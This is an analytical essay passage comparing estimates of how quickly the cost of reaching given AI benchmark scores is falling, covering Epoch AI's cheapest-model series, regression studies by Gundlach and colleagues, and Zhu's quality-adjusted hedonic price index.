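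Even that may be high for an older score. Matching GPT-4's result on WeirdML cost about $0.60 per task in June 2023 and $0.0014 in the summer of 2025, a drop by a factor of about 430 in roughly two years, or about 20 per year. Another weakness of the data is that the analysis applied mid-2025 prices to earlier dates, although hosts may have charged more for open-weight models when they were new. The eleven score levels also share many models, so they are far from independent measurements.

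### Five benchmarks and a 13-fold annual fall

Roodman (2026) made the broadest estimate of this kind for Epoch AI in *The plunging price of thought*. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, including GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath (a difficult mathematics test) and a set of chess puzzles. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a fixed score on these benchmarks has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year.

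The report's treatment of reasoning effort is an important improvement. According to Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* ("When thinking becomes as cheap as electricity", 2026), a Chinese commentary, the report draws a curve for each model showing how its score rises with its reasoning budget, then overlays the curves and takes the lowest cost at each score. Testing each model only at its highest setting would often overstate the cost of reaching a lower target score. For GPT-6 Astra, it would more than quadruple the measured cost of reaching the model's low-effort score.

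Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise the results and break down the average.

| Group | Fall per quarter | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13 |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 |
| A score when first reached | 66% | 75 |
| A score two years later | 32% | 4.7 |

They also find that the cost of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of computing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. These figures are ratios of log rates. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), battery costs fell by a factor of about 100 from 1991 to 2024. That is a log rate of 0.14 a year, and AI's rate of 2.56 is 18 times as high. The comparison covers a few early years of AI but decades of the other technologies.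 If costs usually fall fastest when a technology is young, the choice of period may explain some of AI's lead.

In the summary's main example, the cost fell much faster than the summary's average rate. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3 on January 31, 2025, and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later, a fall by a factor of 725. At the average rate, a factor of 13 a year, the cost would have fallen by a factor of about 47 in that time. Even if it had fallen 66% in each of the six quarters, the rate for a newly reached score, the factor would have been only about 650.

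Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, and TechSpot both repeat the claim that o3 dates from January 2025, but the model OpenAI released on January 31 was the smaller o3-mini. The full o3 followed in April. Either the name or the date in the example must be wrong, and the annual rate depends on which one. A factor of 725 over 18 months is a factor of about 80 a year, while over the roughly 15 months since o3's release it is at least 160 a year.

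The 75% threshold is probably the 81.25% threshold that TechSpot gives for the main GPQA Diamond series, corrected for guessing. On questions with four options, someone who knows 75% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 75 + 25/4 = 81.25% on average.

### Older scores get cheaper more slowly

The cost of reaching a new score falls by 66% per quarter at first, but by 32% per quarter after two years. This slowdown is probably the most useful finding for forecasting. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

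Some of the rapid early fall in cost may come from the method. In the WeirdML data, OpenAI's o1-preview and its much cheaper sibling o1-mini appear on the same day. Had o1-preview come out one day earlier, the series for a 35% score would have started with a huge one-day drop. Developers often release a large model first and a small one soon afterwards, so a cost series that starts with the large model will fall steeply whether or not the technology is improving quickly.

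Whatever the cause, the slowdown greatly changes long projections. If costs keep falling by a factor of 13 a year, reaching a score first achieved today will be 13⁴, or about 28,600, times cheaper in four years. To include the slowdown, we have to assume how the rate changes between the two published values and after the second year. The table compares two scenarios. In the first, the log rate falls evenly for two years and then stays at the equivalent of a 32% fall per quarter. In the second, it keeps shrinking by the same proportion, about 40% a year.

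| Years after the score is first reached | Constant 13 a year | Slows for two years, then steady | Keeps slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 37 | 29 |
| 2 | 169 | 350 | 220 |
| 3 | 2,200 | 1,600 | 730 |
| 4 | 28,600 | 7,700 | 1,500 |

The constant rate understates the fall in cost for the first two years, but by the fourth year it overstates the fall by a factor of about 4 or 19, depending on the slowing path. If reaching the score costs $10 per task today, in four years it would cost about 0.03 cents at the constant rate and 0.13 or 0.7 cents on the slowing paths.

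The error is larger for a score that is already two years old. If the cost of reaching it continues to fall by 32% a quarter, it will fall by a factor of about 480 in four years, one-sixtieth of the factor that the constant rate predicts. A firm that needs only an older, well-established capability should therefore assume that cost falls by a factor nearer 5 than 13 each year.

### How much depends on single models

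The running minimum depends on one model at a time, so a single release can change the whole estimate. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. An analyst who stopped in the spring would have reported almost no change.

*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, uses Artificial Analysis's costs per task. It found that the cost of reaching one index score fell from $1.22 in February 2026 to 2.2 cents in August, a factor of 56 in under six months. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of more than 3,000 in a year, but the same post puts the typical fall over the past year at a factor of about 30. The score behind the headline figure happened to be one that new, cheap models had just reached.

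Combining many scores and benchmarks, as Roodman does, smooths out some of these jumps, but it does less to correct for models that are unusually good at the tests. Appenzeller warned that developers can train a model on MMLU questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without making it more useful. A search for the cheapest qualifying model will tend to pick small models trained this way.

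In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Phi 4 is the final and cheapest model in nine of the 21 series, and all nine are in science, mathematics or programming. It sets no record on MMLU or on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. A small model can be genuinely better at technical problems than at other things, so this pattern doesn't show that Microsoft trained Phi 4 on the test questions. But buyers with other kinds of work could not count on the same savings.

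Luck has a similar effect. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and a model that would average 30% on such questions has roughly a one-in-five chance of scoring 33% on this set. If ten such models take the test and their luck is independent, the chance that at least one reaches 33% is about 90%. The number of cheap models has grown over time, so the running minimum has become more likely to reflect a lucky score, which makes the cost appear to fall faster than it does. Regressions that use many models at once depend less on any single result, and Gundlach and colleagues, who take that approach, estimate a slower fall of 5 to 10 times a year.

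## Regressions that hold score or spending constant

A regression estimates how fast cost falls using many models at once, so no single release determines the result. Gundlach and colleagues fitted two kinds of regression. One predicts a model's cost from its score and the date, which shows how fast cost falls at a fixed score. The other predicts the score from the cost and the date, which shows how fast scores rise at fixed spending. If every model lay exactly on the logit equation for the frontier, both regressions would imply the same rate of fall in cost. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the first implies that cost falls by a factor of about 5 a year, and the second implies a factor of about 16.

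### Archived prices and counted tokens

To find each model's price at the time, Gundlach and colleagues used Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis's price pages from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they took the lowest input price and the lowest output price that any provider offered. They took scores and token counts from Epoch AI, which often runs a test 8 to 16 times, and divided the token counts by the number of runs. Among models that were ever on the frontier, the median cost of one run of GPQA Diamond was eight cents.

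They used the benchmarks GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics), and SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs in real software projects). Much of the cost on SWE-bench Verified comes from stored input, which providers sell at a discount. No historical prices exist for stored input, so they applied current ones. The resulting error is probably small, because they found only one case of a developer changing the price of a proprietary model.

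GPQA Diamond supplied 138 data points from 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified only 21 points from 19 models. Each price change counts as a new point, and proprietary prices hardly ever changed, so nearly all the extra points must come from open-weight models. The regressions treat every point as independent, so their error margins are probably somewhat too narrow.

For the main results, Gundlach and colleagues dropped each model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Models beaten only by later ones stayed in, so every remaining model was on the frontier when it appeared at that price. The rule leaves 53 points on GPQA Diamond, 42 on AIME and 13 on SWE-bench Verified. It also keeps some low-scoring models, because a model cheaper than all earlier ones stays in whatever its score.

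### How fast cost falls at a fixed score

The first regression is:

ln C = b₀ + b₁ logit(a) − λt

C is the cost of running the benchmark, b₁ is the increase in log cost associated with each additional logit of score, and λ is the yearly fall in log cost at a given score, so the annual factor is again e^λ.

| Benchmark | Undominated models | 90% interval | All models | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
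| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 3.8 | 2.1–6.8 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 7.0 | 3.7–13.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7–32 | 1.6 | 0.4–6.9 |

These intervals are wide. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a fixed score could halve as often as every 3.4 months or as slowly as every 9.3. On SWE-bench Verified, the interval extends below 1, which would mean rising costs, so the 13 data points are compatible with no progress.

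Adding the dominated models lowers the rate on all three benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers optimise for more than score and cost on one test, including speed and other abilities. A model that seems expensive for its GPQA Diamond score may be good value for other tasks, so they don't conclude that overall progress is slower. The direction of the regression is another possible explanation, discussed below.

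### Faster at the top of the range

A single λ assumes that cost falls equally fast at every score. Gundlach and colleagues fitted each band of GPQA scores separately, using only the record-low prices in that band, and found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top band and 1.7 in the bottom one. In the band from 40% to 60%, the price dropped suddenly, and no steady exponential decline fits it well. The pooled estimate of 5.3 averages over these differences.

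Few models reach the top band, and they reach it late. In an earlier analysis of token prices, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried the band method on GPQA Diamond and had only two points above 70%. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so the fit gives no estimate of its error. The band method and a pooled regression disagreed even on MMLU-Pro, the broad multiple-choice exam the team mainly used. For open-weight models, the bands gave an average factor of about 12 a year, and the regression gave 3 to 4.

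Research on image recognition had already met the same difficulty. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the computation needed to train an image classifier halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 0.67 months for 88%, which was near the best result of the time. Those rates correspond to annual reductions by factors of about 3, 5 and 250,000. Four points of accuracy cannot plausibly account for the difference between the last two factors, so the last one mainly shows how unstable the method becomes near the best accuracy achieved.

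The pattern in the GPQA bands is probably real, though, because Roodman, with more data, also found that costs fall fastest for newly reached scores. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023, a year before the earliest archived price, so models first reached the scores in the bottom band well before those in the top band. High scores may get cheaper faster because they are difficult or because they are recent, and 19 months of data are hardly enough to separate the two explanations.

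### Why the rates are lower than Epoch AI's

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why they found slower declines than Epoch AI did in 2025, and readers can check those reasons against Epoch AI's price list.

These regressions measure the cost of running a whole test instead of the price of a token. This difference matters for reasoning models, but none of Epoch AI's record-setting models was a reasoning model, so it does little to explain the highest rates.

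The regressions by Gundlach and colleagues also start in April 2024, so they miss the steep early declines. This explains the gap with Epoch AI's estimate well for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's fitted line for that score falls by a factor of 40 a year, but between April and December 2024 the price fell only from $0.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, a factor of about 8 a year. The later start doesn't explain the widely cited factor of 900, because that estimate uses prices from May to December 2024, all within the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

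The remaining reason is that Epoch AI fitted each line to between four and nine prices, compared with 53 points in the main GPQA regression. The small number of prices seems to be the best explanation for the extreme rates, since a line fitted to four prices over seven months can fall almost arbitrarily fast. Pooling also explains part of the gap. Epoch AI reported a rate for each score separately, and when Gundlach and colleagues did the same, their highest rate was 31 a year, well within Epoch AI's range.

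### How fast scores rise at fixed spending

The second regression is the logit equation for the frontier, but with spending in base-10 logs:

logit(a) = α + β log₁₀ C + γt

β is then the gain in logits associated with a tenfold increase in spending, and γ is still the yearly gain at constant spending. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the regression with and without the cost term.

| Benchmark (undominated models) | Yearly gain, cost ignored | Yearly gain, cost held fixed | Gain per tenfold spending |
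|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| AIME | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.1 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

On GPQA Diamond, holding cost fixed reduces the yearly gain by 48%, from 1.30 logits to 0.68. Starting from a score of 50%, a gain of 1.30 logits raises the score to 79%, and a gain of 0.68 raises it to 66%. Holding cost fixed removes about 15% of the yearly gain on AIME and about 19% on SWE-bench Verified, but both reductions are smaller than the standard error of the original figure, so only the GPQA Diamond reduction is distinguishable from noise.

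The size of the reduction follows from simple arithmetic. When a regression leaves out cost, the time coefficient absorbs the effect of any growth in cost:

gain with cost ignored = gain with cost fixed + β × yearly growth in log₁₀ cost

For GPQA Diamond, 1.30 = 0.68 + 0.57 × 1.09, where 1.09 is the yearly growth in the base-10 log of spending. This means the models in the sample became about 12 times as expensive each year. The same calculation for AIME and SWE-bench Verified gives only about a twofold increase per year. Extra spending raises scores by more logits on those two benchmarks than on GPQA Diamond, but it explains less of their progress because spending in those samples grew much more slowly.

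### Did half of GPQA progress come from spending?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that much of the progress on GPQA Diamond can be attributed to higher prices. They report that the trend among record-setting models, a yearly gain of 1.00, was 48% higher than the cost-adjusted trend among undominated models, a yearly gain of 0.68. The difference of 0.32 is about a third of the record trend. The "about half" figure comes from a different comparison, within the undominated sample, where 0.68 is 48% lower than 1.30. It is a coincidence that both comparisons give 48%.

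The record trend is closer to what people usually mean by progress, because the average score of new undominated models depends partly on which products developers release. Many small, cheap releases in one year would lower that average even if the frontier kept moving at the same pace.

An obvious check is to add cost to the regression for the record-setting models themselves.

| Benchmark | Record-setting models | Yearly gain, cost ignored | Yearly gain, cost held fixed | Gain per tenfold spending |
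|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| AIME | 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | −1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.30 |

On GPQA Diamond, adding cost to the regression changes nothing. This is weak evidence that spending played no part in the rise in the record, because the date alone explains 97% of the variation among the seven scores, which leaves cost almost nothing to explain. The AIME row also shows how unreliable such small samples are, since it implies that spending ten times as much on a model lowers its score by 1.5 logits.

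Selecting only models that set records also biases this check. A cheap model can set a record only if its technology is unusually good, while an expensive one can do so partly by writing more tokens. Low cost and good technology therefore tend to go together among record-setters, which hides the benefit of spending.

The seven records therefore don't refute the claim, and capping the budget gives better evidence for it. Gundlach and colleagues plotted the best GPQA score available under several price limits. Progress under the limits levelled off and was slower at lower prices, while the unrestricted record kept rising. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, scores rose at similar rates whatever the limit. The logit equation also fits these findings reasonably well. With γ = 0.68 and β = 0.57, a record gain of 1.00 a year requires the record cost to rise by a factor of 3.6 a year, near the bottom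 of the range of 3 to 18 that the study estimates directly.

Rising spending seems to account for between a third and a half of the measured gains on GPQA Diamond, but for little of the gains on the other two benchmarks.

### Two speeds from the same points

The second regression also implies that the cost of reaching a fixed score falls at a rate of γ/β. For GPQA Diamond, this is 0.68/0.57 = 1.19 powers of ten, or a factor of 16. The first regression gave a factor of 5.3 for the same 53 points.

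The coefficients were published without the base of the logarithm, but the numbers show that it is 10. With natural logs, inverting the second regression would give a rate of e^1.19, or 3.3 a year, which is lower than the first regression's rate. That is impossible here because, when scores rise over time and higher scores cost more, inverting the second regression always gives a fall at least as fast as the first regression does on the same points. Base 10 satisfies this condition. With base 10, the first regression's results can also be approximated from the second's coefficients and R² values (the shares of variation explained), giving 5.4, 12.6 and 4.4, close to the published 5.3, 11.7 and 4.7.

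Both regressions imply that the undominated GPQA models in the sample gained 1.30 logits and became 12.2 times as expensive each year. The regressions give different estimates of how much that gain would have cost with the old technology.

| Step, for GPQA Diamond | Cost regressed on score | Score regressed on cost, then inverted |
|---|---|---|
| One extra logit multiplies cost by | 25 | 57 |
| 1.30 extra logits multiply cost by | 66 | 191 |
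| Actual yearly increase in cost | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Fall in cost at a fixed score | 66/12.2 = 5.4 | 191/12.2 = 16 |

The two prices of a logit differ because the points scatter around the fitted surface, as with the ordinary and reversed regressions on WeirdML. The first regression minimises errors in cost, and the second minimises errors in score. Models with unusually high scores for their date include both expensive models and cheap ones that did well through luck or good engineering. The average cost of the whole group is therefore only moderately high, so the first regression, which predicts cost from score, gives only a moderate increase in cost for a high score. Models that are unusually expensive for their date include some with high scores and others that just have a large markup or wordy answers. The average score of this group is only moderately high, so the second regression gives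 a small gain in accuracy for extra spending, which implies a higher price per logit.

The exact relation is b₁ = r²/β, with both slopes in base-10 logs. r² is the share of the variation in scores that cost explains after the time trend is removed, so b₁ equals 1/β only when r² is 100%. On GPQA Diamond, adding cost to the regression raises R² from 0.41 to 0.88. Cost therefore explains 0.47 of the remaining 0.59, or 80%, and b₁ = 0.80/0.57 = 1.40, compared with 1/β = 1.75.

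Applying the inversion to every sample shows how much depends on this.

| Benchmark | Sample | Cost on score | Score on cost, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Undominated | 5.3 | 16 |
| GPQA Diamond | All models | 3.8 | 15 |
| AIME | Undominated | 11.7 | 29 |
| AIME | All models | 7.0 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Undominated | 4.7 | 17 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All models | 1.6 | 30 |

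In the first direction, including dominated models makes the estimated fall in cost slower on every benchmark. In the other, the estimate is about the same on GPQA Diamond and faster on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Dominated models add scatter, which pushes the two estimates apart, so the slower progress among all models may be largely a product of the regression's direction. In the last row, the most extreme case, cost explains only 16% of the remaining variation in scores, so the data are compatible with almost any rate.

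### Which direction to believe

A firm that wants to know what a model scoring 70% will cost next year can use the first regression, and a firm with a fixed budget can use the second directly. Anyone who wants a single rate of technical progress has to choose between them, and the right choice depends on what causes the scatter.

The first regression underestimates the rate because scores are imperfect measures of ability, affected by both luck and training on similar questions. The same problem arises in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which regresses token prices on estimated capability. Its main specification gives a log rate of 0.51 a year, which rises to between 0.63 and 0.79 after a standard correction for errors in the capability estimates.

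Errors in cost have the opposite effect. A list price includes a markup that doesn't improve accuracy, and differences in markup make β too small and the inverted rate too high. If measurement error were the only source of scatter, the true rate for GPQA Diamond would lie between the two estimates, at 5 to 16 a year. Roodman's average of 13 for five benchmarks is within that range, so the headline figures of "5 to 10" and "13" may conflict less than they seem to.

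Scatter also comes from real differences between developers. Two companies can spend the same amount per task on the same day and get different scores because one has better technology. If that advantage is unrelated to how much they spend, the second regression estimates β correctly, and the faster rate is correct.

But companies choose their spending with their own technology in mind. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, analyses this problem for estimates of progress in training, which divide a time coefficient by an input coefficient, as γ/β does. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the input coefficient includes part of the effect of their skill. It is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If good methods let developers use less data, the coefficient is too low and the estimated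 rate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year is estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between skill and data is 0.5, and as 93% when it is −0.5. These figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

Either case is plausible for spending per task. The company with the best model may also let it reason the longest, or it may reach its target score with a short answer. An error in β can change the estimated rate greatly because β is in the denominator of an exponent. Suppose the GPQA models' yearly gains and rising costs are as measured, but the true β is 25% higher than 0.57. Cost at a fixed score then falls by a factor of 5.5 a year, and rising spending explains 60% of the gain in scores. If β is 25% lower, cost falls by a factor of about 90 a year and spending explains 36%.

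More observations of the same kind would not remove this bias. Whitfill recommends experiments, or data in which spending changes for reasons unrelated to technology. Reasoning-effort settings provide a partial experiment. Running one model at several settings changes the cost without changing the model, so differences between developers do not affect the slope. However, this covers only the choice of how long to reason, and buyers also move along the frontier by switching between small and large models.

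## Quality-adjusted price indices for the whole market

Statistical agencies need to know how prices change across all the models on sale, including those off the frontier. They use price indices to work out how much of a change in spending is a change in output. If spending on AI doubles in a year and the index stays the same, real output has doubled. If the index instead falls by 40%, real output has grown by a factor of 2/0.6, or about 3.3. The price of the cheapest model at a given score is a poor basis for this calculation because customers also spend money on other models.

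The choice of index therefore affects how large AI looks in national statistics. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) quotes economists who argue that AI is hard to see in GDP partly because the price of a given capability falls almost as fast as quality-adjusted output rises, so revenues grow only moderately. Computer chips followed the same pattern for decades.

### Matched-model and hedonic indices

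A matched-model index follows the price of each unchanged product from month to month and averages the changes. A hedonic index regresses price on quality to estimate how prices change at constant quality. To see how they differ, suppose two AI models are on sale in January and a third arrives in February.

| Model | Capability | Price in January | Price in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | $1 | $1 |
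| Large | 2 | $4 | $4 |
| New | 3 | not on sale | $2 |

The matched-model index does not change, because Small and Large cost the same as before and New has no January price for comparison. But anyone who was paying $4 for Large can now buy New, a better model, for $2.

The hedonic index comes from a regression of log price on capability, with a separate price level for each month. Across these five prices, one more unit of capability goes with a price 1.74 times as high. Average capability rises from 1.5 to 2, which would by itself raise the average price by a factor of 1.74^0.5 = 1.32. The average price (a geometric mean) is $2 in both months, so the price at constant quality has fallen by a factor of 1.32, or 24%.

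Tracking the cheapest model gives different results again. The lowest price has halved for a capability of at least 2 but is still $1 for a capability of at least 1.

A matched-model index works well when sellers of older products cut their prices to compete with new ones. It misses most of the change when they leave old prices alone and customers switch to the new products. Zhu cites research showing that the official matched-model index for microprocessors understated the fall in prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of existing chips. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics nevertheless uses matched models, without hedonic adjustment, for software in its consumer price index. A hedonic index handles a changing range of products better. Bajari et al. explain that its estimated prices depend only on a product's characteristics, so it can value a product even in a month when nobody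 sold it.

### Zhu's index for AI models

To build a hedonic index for AI, Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages. Each price is per million tokens and assumes three input tokens for every output token. List prices exclude discounts for large customers, so the index could be wrong about what those customers pay.

The regression also needs a measure of quality, and no single benchmark covers all the models. Zhu instead estimated one capability number, θ, for each of 782 models from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks:

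logit(score) = a(θ − d) + error

Here *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu set *d* to 0 and *a* to 1 for GPQA Diamond, so a model with θ = 0 should score about 50% on that test and a model with θ = 1 about 73%. On a harder benchmark with *d* = 1, the second model should score 50%.

Old and new models have often been tested on different benchmarks. To put the models on one scale, Zhu first fitted ten anchor benchmarks, each with at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and ten from later models. Zhu then fitted the other 54 benchmarks to the anchors' scale.

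In the end, 500 models had both a price and a capability estimate. The price regression is:

ln p = α + βθ + δₜ + error

β is the premium that sellers charge for capability, and δₜ is the price level in month *t*. The change in δₜ from one month to the next is the price change at constant capability. Zhu fitted this regression to 13 months at a time, kept only the movement between the last two months, and then moved the window forward by a month. Joining these movements gives the index.

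Rolling windows allow the price premium for capability to change over time, whereas a single regression for the whole period would have applied one premium throughout. If the capability estimates are taken at face value, a model one standard deviation more capable cost e^1.24 = 3.5 times as much in the first window but only e^0.63 = 1.9 times as much in the last.

### A fall that came from new models

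From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's main hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year in logs (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), which is a factor of 1.7, or 40%, a year. The matched-model index fell by only 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%.

The regression splits each movement into two parts:

change in δ = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, which at the estimated premiums would have raised the log price by 0.58 a year. Subtracting 0.58 from 0.07 gives the quality-adjusted fall of 0.51 a year. As in the three-model example, all of the fall came from sellers offering more capable models at similar prices.

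Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February, and OpenAI's small models GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. Zhu attributes 43% of September's movement to GPT-5 nano alone, so that model accounts for roughly an eighth of the 18-month fall. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing in either month.

The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Its changes add up to +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. The data may not include GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheapest new models, because OpenAI released it around the end of July and Zhu notes that a new release can enter the data a month after its launch. In any case, 0.51 is an average of a steep fall in 2025 and a flat stretch afterwards, so I see no good reason to project it forward.

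The end date also matters because Zhu's price source changed. An earlier version of the paper ran to August 2026 and reported a faster fall of 0.73 a year. But August's prices came from live web pages, while every earlier month's came from archives, and the two sources list different offers. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. These are good reasons to end the main period in July, but Zhu did so only after seeing August's result, and overrode a rule set in advance that would have included August.

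### Contaminated benchmarks

Training a model on a benchmark's questions inflates the model's score, which is called contamination. This doesn't affect the measured rate of price decline if every generation of models gains equally, but it makes the rate wrong if newer models gain more than older ones.

Small errors in scores can cause large errors in the estimated rate at which cost falls. In the earlier example with γ = 0.46 and β = 0.2, cost at a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(γ/β), or about 10, each year. Suppose that growing contamination accounts for 0.1 of the 0.46 yearly gain, which adds only about two points to a score of 70%. The true factor is then e^(0.36/0.2), or about 6.

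Zhu checked the anchor benchmarks for signs of contamination. The most direct test compares models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data. Zhu instead looked for benchmarks on which models from different years scored differently despite having the same estimated capability. Six of the nine anchors with enough data showed such differences: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K and ARC (a school science test unrelated to ARC-AGI). Contamination would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between generations of models. The result for GPQA Diamond is the most troubling because so many estimates of falling costs rely on that benchmark.

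Zhu then rebuilt the capability scale without these six benchmarks. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two scales. Zhu tried three methods of handling errors in the capability estimates in the regression, and the effect on the price index depends on the method.

- **Plausible values**, the main method, replaces each estimate with 20 random draws from the range that the model's scores allow. The draws take no account of prices, which weakens the measured link between capability and price.
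- **Regression calibration** moves each estimate towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month, with larger moves for less certain estimates.
- **Point estimates** treats every capability estimate as exact.

| Method | Yearly log fall, all ten anchors | Yearly log fall, six anchors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
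| Point estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Removing the six benchmarks cuts the rate by more than half under the second and third methods. Under plausible values the reduction is 0.17, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Zhu doesn't know which method is correct for these data. All six central estimates are still at least 4.7 times the matched-model rate, so the claim that matched models miss most of the fall is better supported than any particular estimate of the fall's size.

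### Why the ranking isn't enough

A ranking can stay almost the same while the rate halves because the regression uses the distances between models as well as their order. In the three-model example, suppose New's capability is 10 instead of 3. Small, Large and New stay in the same order, but the hedonic index falls by 8% instead of 24%, even though New is more capable. This happens because a model of capability 10 now costs less than one of capability 2, and the regression can fit both only by making the premium for capability very small. The index then gives little weight to New's extra capability.

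The premium changed in Zhu's data too. With point estimates, removing the six benchmarks barely changed the average capability gain, which went from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. But it cut the typical premium for one standard deviation from 1.00 to 0.48 in log price, so similar progress was worth about half as much.

Researchers often defend a capability scale by showing that it ranks models much as other measures do. Zhu's scale passes such checks. For example, its rank correlation with Epoch AI's capability index is 0.93. But rank correlations can't detect errors in the distances between models. An agency that adjusts prices for AI quality would need to test those distances separately and publish the rates of price change under several reasonable scales.

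This also applies to the OECD's index. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it and found that quality-adjusted prices were falling. The OECD's more recent *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. That is a fall of about 0.7 a year in logs, or a factor of 2 a year, which is within the range of Zhu's six estimates. The OECD's *AIKoD data* page defines quality as a weighted sum of four scores. Different weights, or logits instead of raw scores, would change the distances between models and probably the rate of decline.

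### Why Epoch AI's rate is five times as high

Roodman's estimate for Epoch AI is a factor of 13 a year, or a log rate of 2.56, compared with 0.51 for Zhu's main estimate. The obvious explanation for the gap is that Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu averages across the market. Zhu's data allow a rough test of this explanation.

| Measure | Log fall per year | Annual factor |
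|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Zhu, cheapest model above median capability | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| Zhu, main hedonic index | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| Zhu, cheapest model above the 75th percentile | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| Roodman, cheapest way to reach a score | 2.56 | 13 |

The two capability thresholds are those of January 2025. The price of the cheapest model above the median falls slightly more slowly than the hedonic index. With the higher threshold, the price falls faster than the index, but this closes only 0.33 of the 2.05 gap. Both series are rough because only 14 models cleared the lower threshold at the start and only seven cleared the higher one. Given the uncertainty in the capability estimates, the rate for the higher threshold could be anywhere from 0.22 to 1.45. Even 1.45 is well below 2.56, so the difference between the cheapest model and the average explains only part of the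 gap.

A more promising explanation is that Zhu measures the price per token, while Roodman measures the cost per task. In Roodman and Bye's comparison of o3 with GPT-5.6 Luna, Luna cost $0.0004 per question, which buys at most 333 output tokens at the price OpenAI listed in September 2026. If o3 wrote 7,500 tokens per question at a cost of $0.30, its price would be $40 per million tokens. The 725-fold fall in cost per question would then combine a 33-fold fall in the token price with a 22-fold fall in the number of tokens. Nearly half of the fall, measured in logs, would come from shorter answers, which a token-price index doesn't capture.

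The studies also measure capability differently. Roodman tracks scores on five separate benchmarks, and a small model that is unusually good at one of them can set a new low price there. Zhu's scale combines 64 benchmarks, so one strong result counts for less. In the extreme case of chess, Zhu estimated models' ability from their answers to individual puzzles and found a rank correlation of only 0.098 with general capability, although the comparison covered just 20 models of similar ability.

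Differences in period probably matter less. Zhu's data lack the steep early price cuts of 2023, the year Roodman's data begin, but starting earlier does not generally raise Zhu's rate. A single regression covering February 2024 to July 2026 gives a fall of only 0.26 a year, with an interval that includes zero. The very steep fall in cost between o3 and Luna also happened almost entirely within Zhu's main period.

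Zhu's index also gives every listing equal weight, whether or not anyone uses it. For 56 models, Zhu had 2025 usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. A hedonic index for these models fell by 1.94 a year in logs with equal weights and by 3.07 when weighted by the tokens customers used. The second figure means that quality-adjusted prices fell by a factor of about 22 a year, faster than Roodman's rate, though its interval runs from 1.70 to 4.06. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and may be more sensitive to price than most. Still, these results are a reason not to treat 0.51 as a typical customer's saving. An official index would need spending data that providers do not publish.

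### The missing price per task

An index of cost per task would make the two studies easier to compare. The OECD warns that agents use far more tokens per task than earlier uses of AI, and this increase could outweigh the fall in token prices. Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, then ran the hedonic regression on the resulting costs.

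| Method | Period | Yearly log change in price per task |
|---|---|---|
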